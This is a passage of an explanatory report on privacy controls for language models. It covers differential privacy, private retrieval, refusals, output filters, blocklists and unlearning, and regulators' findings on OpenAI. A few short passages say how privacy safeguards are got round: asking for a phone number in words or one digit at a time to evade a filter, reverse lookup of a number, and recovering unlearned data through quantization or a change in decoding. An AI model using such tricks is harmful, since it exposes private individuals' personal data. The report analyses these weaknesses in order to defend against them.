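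Leaks through retrieval are also easier to investigate, because the system can record which passages it fetched for each answer. The hospital could then trace a disclosure to a particular note and correct the rule that let it through. Nobody outside the companies could trace why chatbots kept giving strangers the phone number of Fernando, the Spanish engineer.

These advantages depend on how carefully the organisation runs the system. Permissions do not limit what a permitted document reveals, although differentially private retrieval tries to do this by restricting each document's influence on the answer. When a note is deleted, the organisation must also delete any copies in saved conversations, the assistant's memory and reports the assistant has written. Tran and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration in which Copilot exposed a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted.

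## Formal guarantees and output controls

Permissions and deletion control which documents reach a model, but they don't limit what its answers can reveal about the people in those documents. An output guarantee sets that limit by stating how much a system's outputs can disclose, and to which users or attackers. Exclusion rules don't provide such a guarantee, although people often assume they do. Differential privacy provides one with a mathematical proof, but it covers less than many people expect. Developers also use refusals, blocklists, filters and unlearning, which have no such proof and depend on testing.

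### The definition and its arithmetic

Suppose a hospital trained its assistant twice, once with Ilona Varga's note and once without it. Training involves random choices, so each attempt could produce many different models. Differential privacy requires the chances of getting any particular kind of model to be similar in both cases. Tang, Flemings and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give the standard definition. A randomized method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of outputs E:

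Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Here E could be all the models that complete "The harpsichord maker's name is" with "Ilona Varga". The smaller ε is, the less her note can change the chance of getting such a model. The other number, δ, allows for cases in which that limit fails, and developers set it close to zero.

At ε = 2, ignoring δ, one record can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. If training without Varga's note had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that names her, training with it has a chance of at most 7.4 in a million. A 10% chance could rise to as much as 74%. Someone who initially put the chance that the hospital had used her note at 50% could become at most 88% sure of it by studying the model.

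The limit applies to the trained model itself, so it covers every later prompt and attack, including attacks not yet invented. It also needs no list of categories. The method limits the influence of the whole note, so it protects Varga's trade as much as her name.

The protection weakens quickly when several records contain the same fact. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, give the limit for a group of c records as e^(εc). Here is what that means at ε = 2 for a phone number that a model would otherwise have a one-in-a-million chance of revealing:

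| Protected records containing the number | Largest possible factor | Largest possible chance of revealing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| 2 | 55 | 55 in a million |
| 5 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 485 million | Almost 100% |

If the number appears in ten records, the factor is e²⁰, and the guarantee offers almost no protection. The model may still not reveal the number, since actual leakage is usually well below the limit, but the proof no longer rules out disclosure. The guarantee is weakest for repeated details, which are also the ones models memorize most readily.

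### How private training works

The usual method is called DP-SGD. Ordinary training calculates gradients, which are lists of small changes to the weights that would make the training examples easier to predict. DP-SGD adds clipping and noise:

1. It draws a random batch and calculates a separate gradient, g, for each example.
2. It clips any gradient longer than a set limit C, shrinking it to length C: g × min(1, C/‖g‖).
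3. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C in every direction.
4. It divides the result by the batch size and updates the weights.

A rare phone number tends to produce a long gradient because the model predicts it badly. If the gradient has length 8 and the clipping limit C is 1, clipping reduces it to an eighth of its size. The added noise then makes it hard to tell whether the example was in the batch. The model still learns a pattern found in thousands of notes, such as nausea after taking levodopa, because the notes' contributions add up while the noise stays the same size. Private training therefore works better with very large batches. The developer calculates the final ε and δ by combining the privacy loss from all the training steps.

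### The smoker and the cancer study

Dwork and Naor prove that no useful release of data can, in general, achieve a privacy goal they trace to a 1977 paper by Dalenius. The goal is that nobody can use a system to learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without it, which is what a patient might expect privacy to mean.

Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, illustrates the problem with a smoker called Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and her insurance premiums rise. The finding would have harmed her even if she had never taken part in the study, so deleting her record would not help. Suppressing the finding would protect her premiums, but then she would not learn that she had a good reason to quit.

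The proof covers any release from which readers learn something they could not have guessed. Suppose somebody who knows the data converts the published results into a string of random-looking digits, 0110, and uses it as a key to disguise a secret about Mary, 1011. They write 1 wherever the two strings differ and 0 wherever they match, which gives 1101. Someone who has only 1101 learns nothing about the secret, but someone who also has the published results can work out the key, reverse the calculation and recover 1011. The results have therefore exposed Mary's secret even though they do not mention her.

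Dwork and Naor concede that this attacker is "arguably contrived", but ordinary background knowledge can have the same effect. If you know that a woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, you can work out her height from a table of average heights. Similarly, the hospital's assistant could infer Varga's illness from her levodopa even if it had not been trained on her note.

Differential privacy therefore guarantees only that Varga is not much worse off than if the hospital had left her note out. A perfect exclusion rule would achieve roughly the same for her note. Neither would stop the assistant from inferring her illness from something a user types, guessing her email address from her name or fetching her original note from live records.

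### What counts as one record

The definition assumes that data comes in records and that each person's secrets are in their own record. That assumption suits a table of patients with one row each, but Brown and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that it is a poor fit for ordinary text.

In an example from Brown and colleagues, Alice tells Bob in a chat that she is getting divorced. Bob asks what will happen with custody of her children, and later tells Charlie the news. If a record is one message, removing Alice's message leaves two others that reveal the divorce. If a record is everything one person wrote, removing Alice's messages still leaves Bob's. If a record is a whole conversation, removing the one between Alice and Bob still leaves Bob's conversation with Charlie. Brown and colleagues also found an email in the Enron collection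 in which an employee sent his wife's Social Security number to a colleague. A guarantee for each author would cover the employee's emails as a unit, but not what other people wrote about his wife.

A larger unit covers more of these cases, but no unit is large enough to cover them all. Facts that many people know can still be secret. For example, more than 300 journalists worked on the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, for over a year before publishing. An ideal guarantee would treat each secret as a record, but the developer would then have to find every passage that refers to it. Differential privacy is attractive largely because it doesn't require this search.

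Brown and colleagues accept that training with differential privacy is better for the individual than training without it, and that it works well for data such as a person's search history, which usually stays in one place. They prefer training only on text that people intended to be public. This is also an exclusion rule, and it is demanding because much of the publicly accessible web was never meant for a general audience.

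### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model that was, at its release, the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Google trained the model, which has 1 billion weights, on the same 13 trillion tokens as its Gemma 2 models. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences of text, spread over 2,048 chips.

Google's guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which might contain several short web pages or part of a long one. Google counts repeated sequences as separate records, and its sampling could include the same document up to seven times, although fewer than three was typical. For a page that appeared seven times, the ε bound would allow its inclusion to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. The guarantee would offer no meaningful protection for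 a phone number copied across hundreds of websites.

In practice VaultGemma seems to memorize very little. Google took about a million samples of training text, gave each model 50 tokens from every sample and compared its continuation with the next 50. It counted a match if the two differed by no more than 10%. All the ordinary Gemma models produced some matches, and VaultGemma produced none. However, this test checks for long passages, so a model that revealed a phone number but got the surrounding words wrong would pass.

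The cost is a much weaker model:

| Benchmark (% correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 52 | 71 | 51 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39 | 61 | 48 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11 | 40 | 6 |

Google describes VaultGemma's performance as comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Part of the gap with Gemma 3 may come from improvements unrelated to privacy, since VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 design.

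Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that the private model, VaultGemma, also states more falsehoods. They asked several models to write encyclopedia articles, split each article into claims and had another model check them against Wikipedia. On scientific topics, 40% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50% for both Gemma 3 and a larger Gemma 2 model trained on the same kinds of data. VaultGemma scored about the same as GPT-2 (39%), which was released before the Wikipedia articles were written, even though VaultGemma had probably been trained on them.

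Differential privacy can reduce what a model learns from fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on Wikipedia articles, including new ones about AI. Without differential privacy, 38% of the model's claims on the AI topics were correct, compared with 34% at ε = 16 and 32% at the stricter setting of ε = 8. The original model, which had never trained on those articles, scored 33%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 had apparently taught it almost nothing about them. Human reviewers also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

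The likely reason is that noise spreads the model's predictions over more words, including wrong ones. A private model that has failed to learn a fact often gives a false answer instead of leaving the fact out. To test how much repetition a model needs to learn a fact, the researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times in each pass. At ε = 13 or below, the model did not learn even the facts that appeared 60 times in each pass.

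These thresholds come from a small model and a tiny dataset, where noise does more damage than it would in VaultGemma's huge batches. The conflict between privacy and usefulness is harder to avoid, because the method cannot distinguish private facts from useful ones. It treats a rare side effect in a single case report much like a patient's address in a single letter.

A hospital could avoid training an entire model with differential privacy by using it only to fine-tune an ordinary model on the hospital's notes. The privacy guarantee would then cover only those notes. The VaultGemma team warns that calling such a model "private" can be misleading, because it may have memorized personal data during pre-training. Lukas and colleagues extracted far less personal data after private fine-tuning, but they had excluded details the model had already learned before fine-tuning.

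### Differentially private retrieval

Private training does not protect documents that a system looks up later, so researchers have applied the same privacy definition to retrieval. Here the protected record is a document in the collection, and the output is the answer. Tang and colleagues' DP-KSA method relies on the fact that a few keywords are enough to answer many questions.

Suppose an employee asks when the lift will be working, and the search finds 40 emails about it. The method works like this:

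1. The model answers the question 40 times, using a different email each time.
2. The system counts how many answers contain each word. "Tuesday" might appear in 31, "morning" in 28, "stairs" in 6 and "Achterberg" in 1.
3. It looks for a large gap in the counts, here between 28 and 6, adding noise to the choice.
4. If a noisy test confirms that the gap is greater than 2, it releases the words above the gap.
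5. The model answers the original question again, given only the words "Tuesday" and "morning".

Changing one email changes only one of the 40 answers, so each count can move by at most 1 and the gap by at most 2. Because the gap is 22, the same words would have the highest count whichever email was changed. Rosalind Achterberg's operation stays out of the final prompt because only one email mentions it.

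For the same reason, the method cannot answer a question that depends on one document. If only Desmond's email gives the time of the repair, the gap is too small and the model has to answer without any documents. This may be acceptable for a public helpline that answers common questions, but it would be useless to Dr Hale, who needs to know one patient's dose.

The guarantee holds against people who can only send questions and read answers. It does not cover the model's training data, which Tang and colleagues treat as public. Privacy loss also accumulates with each question. By the simplest calculation, ten answers at ε = 1 from the same documents add up to ε = 10, a factor of about 22,000 (e^10). Dwork warns that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy". An operator who wants a meaningful limit on privacy loss must eventually stop answering or make the answers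 less accurate.

Accuracy can fall a long way even before then. *ScoreShield* (2026), which adds privacy to the similarity scores used in a search, reports that ordinary retrieval raised Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on a question-answering test from a baseline of 46% to 55%. With differential privacy, accuracy fell to 39% at ε = 1 and about 40% at ε = 10, both below the baseline. It recovered to between 52% and 55% at ε = 100, but the formal limit at that setting is meaningless because e¹⁰⁰ has 44 digits.

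Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026), in *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, argue that developers may not need a formal guarantee to stop known attacks. Their method multiplies every embedding by the same secret table of random numbers. This shortens the embeddings but roughly preserves the distances between them, so the search still finds relevant passages, though not always the exact one an attacker wanted. They compared it with an earlier differentially private method, repeating each attack ten times:

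| Protection | Answer quality on court judgments (F1) | Court details leaked | Items leaked from web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 21% | 358 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | 88 | 3% | 0 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 20 | 94 | 3% | 203 |
| Random projection | 95 | 2% | 23 |

The web-text results show that a guarantee at ε = 20 may provide little protection. The system was differentially private, yet it leaked more than half as many items as a system with no protection. Random projection did much better in this test, but the system still put whole passages into the prompt, and nothing in the method stops a model from repeating them. The instruction that He and colleagues tested had also stopped some earlier attacks completely, but it failed against a new one.

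### Refusals and output filters

Refusal training fine-tunes a model to decline certain requests. A refusal can stop a disclosure whether the model memorized the information, guessed it or found it through a search, so it can prevent leaks that filtering the training data cannot.

OpenAI says it trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to refuse requests for private or sensitive details, even those available on the web. But the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports that OpenAI's definition of such details was narrower than the law's and did not cover, for example, opinions or rumours about individuals. The regulators found that these models had made false statements about private individuals. When they asked both models the same questions, GPT-4 with web search disclosed more personal data than GPT-3.5, which could not search. A developer that adds search to a product therefore needs to retest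 the product's refusals.

OpenAI has since retired both models, but refusals in newer products also have gaps. In Matt Novak's 2026 test, Gemini refused to give his phone number but named him when he typed the number in. A refusal is a learned response to certain kinds of request, and a model may not recognise the same request in another form. A model may also refuse a reasonable request, such as one for a shop's phone number.

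An output filter checks the answer after the model has written it. It can use the same detectors as scrubbing, but here the attacker can influence the text it checks. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is weak on digits written out as words, so a user could ask for a phone number in that form, or one digit at a time. Average recall on ordinary text therefore does not reliably predict how well the filter will resist an attack.

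An output filter is still the most direct way to protect someone like Fernando, the Spanish engineer whose number chatbots gave out as a business contact. It could block his number even if no one knew why the models produced it. A rule against all phone numbers would also block the pharmacy's real number, so the company running the chatbot would need either a list of numbers to block or a reliable way to check who each number belongs to.

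### OpenAI's blocklist and people who share a name

OpenAI keeps a blocklist for people who ask it to correct or delete their personal data. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada sets out the company's account. OpenAI first tries to verify that the data belongs to the person making the request, for example by email address or phone number. If someone asks for a correction, it checks whether ChatGPT actually produces the false statement and may try to fix the model by fine-tuning it. If that does not work, it adds the person's verified details, such as their name, to the blocklist. One filter then looks for those details in users' prompts and another in ChatGPT's answers.

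A filter that matches only a name cannot distinguish between people who share it. ChatGPT gave Matt Novak a phone number that belonged to a different Matt Novak. If OpenAI used such a filter to protect one of them, it would also block answers about the other, who might want customers to find him. Without a block, both would remain exposed. OpenAI told the regulators that it considers shared names case by case, and that it does not block information when it cannot verify that the information relates uniquely to the person asking. The regulators noted that such verification will often be impossible. People with common names are therefore less likely to get protection, and OpenAI gave no figures for how many requests it can verify.

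OpenAI may also refuse a request from a public figure, which it generally defines as someone with a Wikipedia page. It can now block a single detail about such a person and leave the rest available. This reduces the side effects of blocking a name, but the filter must be able to recognise the detail. A date of birth is fairly easy to match, but a false accusation of bribery is much harder because a model can word it in many ways.

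The blocklist works only for people who know they have a problem and ask for help. It also requires the company to keep the data being suppressed and check every conversation against it, which an absolute ban on processing that data would forbid.

### Unlearning and why it can fail

Removing the information from the model would make the blocklist unnecessary, but OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that this is not currently feasible. Training adjusts billions of weights repeatedly, and each adjustment depends on the earlier ones. The influence of one web page is spread across the model and mixed with that of everything else, and OpenAI has no record of which text changed which weights. The company would have to train a new model without the page to be certain of removing its influence.

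Machine unlearning tries to approximate that result with much less computation. Many methods reverse ordinary training by adjusting the model's weights to make the text it should forget harder to predict. Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs*, propose a different method for a hospital that has trained a model on its records and wants to share the model. They reset half of the neurons in the model's last layer at random, then briefly retrain it on the same records but exclude a list of identifiers from what it learns to predict. After a single pass through the data, the model repeated far fewer of the listed identifiers. They tested only small, old models, and a model could still learn any identifier missing from the list.

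Compressing a model can also bring back information that unlearning seemed to have removed. Companies often compress a model before release by rounding its weights, a process called quantization, to make it cheaper to run. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.42 to 0.44. If compression rounds weights to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.4 and the change disappears. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that compression can restore 80% or more of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

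*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. Compressing the weights to 8 bits did no harm, but compressing them to 4 bits brought back forgotten content, even in models that had passed an audit at full precision. None of the methods combined thorough forgetting, good general performance and resistance to compression. Auditors should therefore test the compressed version that users will receive as well as the original.

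Newer unlearning methods hold up better under compression. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) measured how much of the forgotten books and news articles a model could still repeat word for word after 4-bit compression. On a scale of 0 to 100, the score stayed below 1 for the books and rose from 1 to 6 for the news. The score for knowledge of what the news articles said rose more, from 19 to 29. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reports substantially better resistance when the unlearning process is adjusted to allow for rounding. Compression may therefore be a fixable problem.

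*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing how the system chooses words from the model's probabilities recovered far more forgotten private information than compression did. With one unlearning method, the model's ordinary answers contained less and less of the information as unlearning continued, but this technique recovered more and more of it. The method had apparently changed how the model represented the information without erasing it, so a developer who tests only ordinary answers could wrongly conclude that the information was deleted. At some settings the technique recovered nothing, so unlearning does not always fail in this way.

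### What each control promises, to whom and at what cost

| Control | What it promises | To whom | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion rule for training data | The model does not train on listed data that the filter finds | People whose details fit the list and the detector | Lost detail in the training text |
| Differentially private training | One record has limited influence on the model | People whose information is in one or very few records | A less accurate model and more computing |
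| Differentially private retrieval | One document has limited influence on the answers | People in the document collection, for a limited number of questions | Poor answers when only one document is relevant |
| Refusals and output filters | The product withholds information that it recognises as private | Anyone, but only when people use the developer's own product | Refusals of legitimate requests |
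| Blocklist | The product withholds particular details | People who ask and can prove who they are | Blocked namesakes and a list of sensitive details |
| Unlearning | The model no longer reproduces chosen data in tests | People whose data the developer chose to remove | Possible damage to other abilities, and repeated audits |

The first two controls also protect people against someone who has a copy of the model's weights. Refusals, filters and blocklists protect them much less, because anyone running an open model can leave out the filters and fine-tune the model to stop refusing. This matters less for a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

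Exclusion rules and differential privacy work well together. If a phone number appears in ten protected records, a guarantee at ε = 2 gives it almost no protection. If scrubbing and deduplication remove nine of the ten copies, the largest possible factor falls from 485 million to 7.4. Google likewise filtered out some personal data before training VaultGemma. The combination works less well when a filter misses every copy for the same reason.

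Neither control helps when the assistant has a legitimate reason to use the data. Dr Hale needs the assistant to state Varga's diagnosis, but the receptionist probably does not. Brown and colleagues point out that people keep secrets by judging whom to tell, not by forgetting them. The hospital can build part of that judgement into its permissions by letting only Dr Hale search the full note. It would still need an output control for the receptionist, who might ask why Varga takes levodopa.

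## What regulators found when they examined developers

Outsiders can seldom check whether a company's filters and refusals work as described. A privacy regulator can demand documents, question employees and sometimes inspect the data, but what it can establish depends on how much of this the company allows. In 2026, four Canadian regulators published findings on OpenAI that rest mainly on the company's own account of its systems. Italy's regulator inspected IQVIA, a health data company, and reported how many patients the company's supposedly anonymous database still identified directly.

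### Three years of questions and no access to the systems

The Canadian case began in April 2023 with a complaint that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed someone's personal data without consent. A month later, the federal privacy commissioner replaced the resulting inquiry with a joint investigation alongside the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published the findings on 6 May 2026. They concern GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation started. The regulators considered OpenAI's newer safeguards but did not assess its newer models.

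OpenAI's lawyers sent extensive written answers, including results from the company's internal evaluations. Investigators also interviewed several employees. Between November 2023 and May 2024, they tested ChatGPT in a laboratory, with the same access as an ordinary user. They also read news reports and published studies, but used them only as illustrations, not as evidence for their findings.

The regulators asked to examine OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI refused, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. The regulators therefore could not search the training data or run the filters on a sample of it. They accepted OpenAI's admission that it handles personal data, which is reasonable because a company has little motive to admit this falsely. OpenAI's statements about how well its safeguards work deserve more caution, and much of the regulators' report depends on them.

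### What OpenAI left out of the training data and what it kept

The two models were pre-trained on trillions of words of text. OpenAI said more than 99% of it came from publicly accessible websites and the rest from licensed collections. OpenAI removed duplicates, pirated material, adult sites and other harmful content, and it did not collect pages behind a paywall or login. For GPT-4, it also removed sites that compile personal information about people. Its current exclusions include genealogy sites and sites that provide personal contact details.

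OpenAI did not exclude social media, sites aimed at children, or sites that may contain sensitive information about other vulnerable groups. Discussion forums probably stayed in as well. Excluding whole sites removes a lot of personal data with little effort, since one directory may list thousands of phone numbers. But it doesn't remove a post describing a neighbour's breakdown on a forum that wasn't excluded.

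The regulators concluded that the training data "necessarily included" sensitive information, such as medical and financial details, religious and political beliefs, and information about children. Other people had posted some of it without the subjects' knowledge. The regulators inferred this from the sites that OpenAI kept and the lack of any masking before pre-training. The inference is safe, given what Hong and colleagues found in a public image collection, but it cannot establish how much sensitive data the models processed or memorized.

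OpenAI called the personal data incidental to its need for a large and varied body of text. The regulators disagreed because there was so much of it, although they accepted that OpenAI had not specifically sought it. OpenAI also argued that removing all personal data would be neither feasible nor desirable, because a model has to learn how such details fit into a sentence, and to recognise the private details it should refuse to give. Quebec's regulator accepted that point. It is a fair objection to the strictest exclusion rules, but invented names and addresses could probably teach a model much of this.

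Conversations that OpenAI used for fine-tuning went through another company's filter. The filter removed certain identifiers but left opinions and personal characteristics, including ones that reveal ethnicity, sexual orientation or health. If a user asked how to support a sister with bipolar disorder, the filter might have removed the sister's name and kept her diagnosis.

OpenAI also detached the conversations from user accounts, used only a small share of them and told its human reviewers to leave out anything that might be personal data. The regulators found that these measures together reduced the risk enough to make the use of conversations proportionate. Three of the four still found that OpenAI lacked valid consent, because a filter that lowers the risk does not establish that users agreed to the use of their conversations.

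### The new masking tool and the evidence for it

After receiving the preliminary findings, OpenAI told the regulators about a new tool that masks identifying details in web text, licensed text and conversations before training. The tool has replaced the third-party filter, and OpenAI says it used the new tool throughout the training of the models that now run ChatGPT.

According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, OpenAI says the tool uses context to tell private individuals from public figures and fictional characters. It can therefore mask a politician's home number but keep the office number. OpenAI also says the tool detects kinds of personal data it was never trained to recognise. The tool masks identifiers but leaves opinions and characteristics in the text, so it can protect someone whose name appears beside a diagnosis but would do little for the vet by the ferry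 landing.

OpenAI submitted two internal evaluations. The first used PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark that OpenAI also used to test Privacy Filter, its public masking model. After OpenAI fine-tuned the new tool on a small part of the benchmark, the tool had a recall of 98% to 99% and a false positive rate of 3% to 6%.

The regulators' report defines the false positive rate as the proportion of text instances that the tool wrongly flags, which could mean two very different things. Suppose a file contains 1,000 personal details and 100,000 harmless words, and the tool finds 980 of the details:

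| Meaning of a 3% false positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The tool flags 3% of the harmless words | 3,000 | 25% |
| 3% of the items that the tool flags are harmless | About 30 | 97% |

The second meaning is more likely, since OpenAI reported 94% precision for Privacy Filter on the same benchmark.

Fine-tuning a model on part of a benchmark prepares it for the rest, and this greatly raised Privacy Filter's score on another collection. The resulting score is a good guide to performance on text that resembles the benchmark, but a less reliable one for a web crawl, which contains many kinds of page that nobody has labelled.

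For the second evaluation, professional annotators labelled 80,000 synthetic chat excerpts. OpenAI said the tool's decisions substantially matched the annotators' and that the tool far outperformed the old filter. The regulators' report includes no recall figure for this test. Synthetic chats also resemble user conversations more closely than they resemble the web pages that make up most of the training data.

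Both evaluations measure what the tool removes from text before training, without asking a trained model about anyone. Recall alone cannot give the rate of leaks, which also depends on how many copies of each missed detail remain. ChatGPT may also find numbers that the tool masked if it searches the web.

OpenAI could measure how masking affects outputs by training two small models on the same web text, one with masking and one without, and asking both about the same private individuals. Lukas and colleagues made this kind of comparison with court judgments. OpenAI could also ask its current models about people who were never in the training data, to find out how many correct answers are guesses, and repeat the questions with web search on.

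The federal office accepted that the tool, combined with OpenAI's other measures, can significantly reduce the personal data in training sets and the risk of disclosure in answers. The evaluations directly support the claim about training sets, at least for text like the benchmark. It is also reasonable to expect a lower risk of disclosure, because scrubbing has reduced extraction in training experiments, but the regulators had no measurement of how much lower it would be.

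The regulators also argued that the tool's existence demonstrates that less invasive ways of training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would have been available at a comparable cost. This is harder to accept, because OpenAI developed the tool years later and may not have been able to build it before releasing ChatGPT in 2022. The regulators themselves acknowledged that the company may have faced technical obstacles.

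### What the regulators learned about ChatGPT's answers

The only figures OpenAI gave the regulators on whether its models withheld private information came from an internal evaluation. OpenAI said GPT-3.5 blocked 98% of "private or sensitive information" and GPT-4 blocked 100%, but supplied nothing to corroborate this. The evaluation also covered only what OpenAI classed as private or sensitive, and the company did not measure how often its models repeated opinions or rumours about people. A model could therefore score 100% and still repeat a rumour that a named accountant took bribes.

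Even a genuine score of 100% is weak evidence if the test is small. If a model passes all n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 perfect results, that limit is 0.3%, or 3,000 disclosures per million similar requests. The limit applies to real use only if the test questions resemble what users ask, including users trying to get around a refusal.

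The regulators then asked how often ChatGPT's statements about people were true. OpenAI had not measured this for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. It cited an outside study that put ChatGPT's rate of invented statements at 3%, but that study tested summaries of documents supplied to the model. OpenAI's own general tests covered nine subjects, none of which was facts about individuals. In those tests, GPT-4 was 70% to 80% accurate, depending on the subject, and GPT-3.5 was 19 percentage points less accurate on average.

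OpenAI has since published tests that do concern people. Models answered one set of questions, called PersonQA, without web access, and their accuracy ranged from 15.5% for a small open model to 70% for GPT-4.5. A later model, GPT-5-Thinking, did much better on a different test, which involved writing biographies of notable people. Its rate of false statements was 3.7% without web access and 1.0% with it.

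These tests examine outputs, but they reward accuracy. If a chatbot correctly states that a private individual has epilepsy, an accuracy test counts the answer as a success, even though it should fail a privacy test. False statements raise a different problem for exclusion rules. In one of the investigators' own tests, ChatGPT wrongly said that an academic had worked on a particular research project and repeated the claim when asked to confirm it. If the model invented this, the training data contained no such statement for a filter to remove.

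The investigation did not establish how often ChatGPT disclosed personal data. The investigators documented individual failures, and the false accusations of harassment and bribery they mention had come to light through the press. OpenAI argued that there was no concrete evidence of a systemic problem with inaccurate personal information. This defence is weak because OpenAI had not measured the accuracy of such information, but the regulators had no error rate to cite either.

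### One set of facts and different conclusions

The four regulators agreed on most of the facts and agreed that OpenAI had broken the law in training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They disagreed about whether its new measures fixed the violations, mainly because their laws have different rules on consent.

| Regulator | What its law asks about text from the web | Could masking satisfy it? | Outcome on consent |
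|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | Would people reasonably expect this use, and how much risk remains? | Yes, with other measures | Conditionally resolved |
| British Columbia and Alberta | Did people give OpenAI the data for this purpose, or receive notice and a chance to decline? | No | Unresolved |
| Quebec | Did OpenAI check that people had been properly informed or had consented? | No | Unresolved |

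Canadian federal law recognises implied consent, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada interpreted the law flexibly, balancing privacy against freedom of expression and the needs of business. It reasoned that masking and refusals lower the risk to private individuals, and that people now know more about how companies train AI. It therefore concluded that OpenAI could rely on implied consent for future models, even though their training data will probably still include some private individuals' details. The office classed the whole complaint as "well-founded and conditionally resolved", meaning that OpenAI had broken the law but had made commitments that would settle the matter if kept.

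The laws of British Columbia and Alberta set specific conditions for consent that a person has not expressly given. A woman who described her divorce on a forum in 2014, for example, did not give the post to OpenAI, did not write it so that a company could train a chatbot, and received no notice from OpenAI that she could refuse. Masking her name makes ChatGPT less likely to connect her with the divorce, but changes none of those facts. Both provinces' privacy regulators welcomed the new measures but found them insufficient. They left the question of consent unresolved and declined to reach a conclusion about future models.

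Quebec's regulator judged consent more case by case. It accepted that people who publish information about themselves on a website may agree to its reuse if the site has properly informed them. But OpenAI had not documented any checks on whether its sources had done so. Quebec also requires technology products to default to their most private settings, whereas ChatGPT used people's conversations for training unless they switched this off. The regulator considered the issues of OpenAI's purposes, handling of individual rights and accountability conditionally resolved, but left consent and retention unresolved.

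The dispute over retention is about the unfiltered data, which OpenAI keeps after its masking tool has produced a cleaned version for training. OpenAI says it needs the unfiltered data to repeat experiments, audit its models and improve its filters. When it no longer needs a dataset for these purposes, it moves the dataset to an archive that only a small group of employees can open. The unfiltered data may include pages that their authors have since deleted, as well as adult sites and other material that OpenAI removes before training. An intruder who gained access could find personal data that no current model has processed.

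The federal office accepted the archive on condition that OpenAI restrict its use and regularly review whether it still needs each dataset. Quebec's regulator said OpenAI must either tell users specifically about this kind of storage or destroy or anonymise the data once it has served its purpose.

### OpenAI's objections and commitments

OpenAI disagreed with the findings and said it had complied with the laws in most respects. It argued that the regulators had no authority over anything it did before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, because it had no office or employees in Canada at the time. The regulators answered that it had used data from and about Canadians to build ChatGPT.

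On consent, OpenAI argued that people who post on the open web without restrictions have weaker expectations of privacy. It cited an Alberta court ruling that such people expect search engines to index their posts. The regulators replied that a search engine directs users to an existing page, whereas ChatGPT generates new text that may be false. They added that nobody could have expected their old posts to train a kind of product that did not yet exist.

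OpenAI listed tokenization as a safeguard because it converts text into numbers, so the model does not use the text in its original form. But the conversion is reversible, and it is reversed whenever a model's output is turned back into words. The models that leaked phone numbers and email addresses in extraction studies all processed text as tokens.

OpenAI's stronger argument was that personal data in ChatGPT's answers would most likely be information that appears widely on the internet. This fits the research on memorization, since models retain repeated details more readily. However, a person whose number appears on hundreds of copied pages may not have wanted it on any of them. The argument also does not cover answers based on web search, which may include personal data that appears on only one page.

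The regulators had recommended that OpenAI stop collecting training data from sources with a lot of personal information, such as social media and forums, and that it untrain its models or show why it could not. OpenAI's eventual commitments were more modest. It agreed to publish and promote a blog post about its privacy practices, describe its data sources more clearly, warn people without an account before their first prompt, make exported data easier to read, and report on the controls around its archive. It will send the regulators evidence every quarter until it has met them all.

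Only one of these commitments concerns what the models will disclose. OpenAI agreed to test, within six months, a safeguard that makes the models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' young relatives, even when that information appears on a web page. The commitments do not require OpenAI to measure how often ChatGPT discloses private individuals' data, so the quarterly reports could all be satisfactory without including that figure.

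### A million patient records that IQVIA called anonymous

IQVIA analyses health data for drug companies and researchers. On 23 September 2026, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined its Italian subsidiary €7 million over a database covering about a million patients of 800 family doctors. The European Data Protection Board's summary of the decision, *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*, reports that after inspections in April 2025 the authority found that the data was not anonymous, although IQVIA had said it was.

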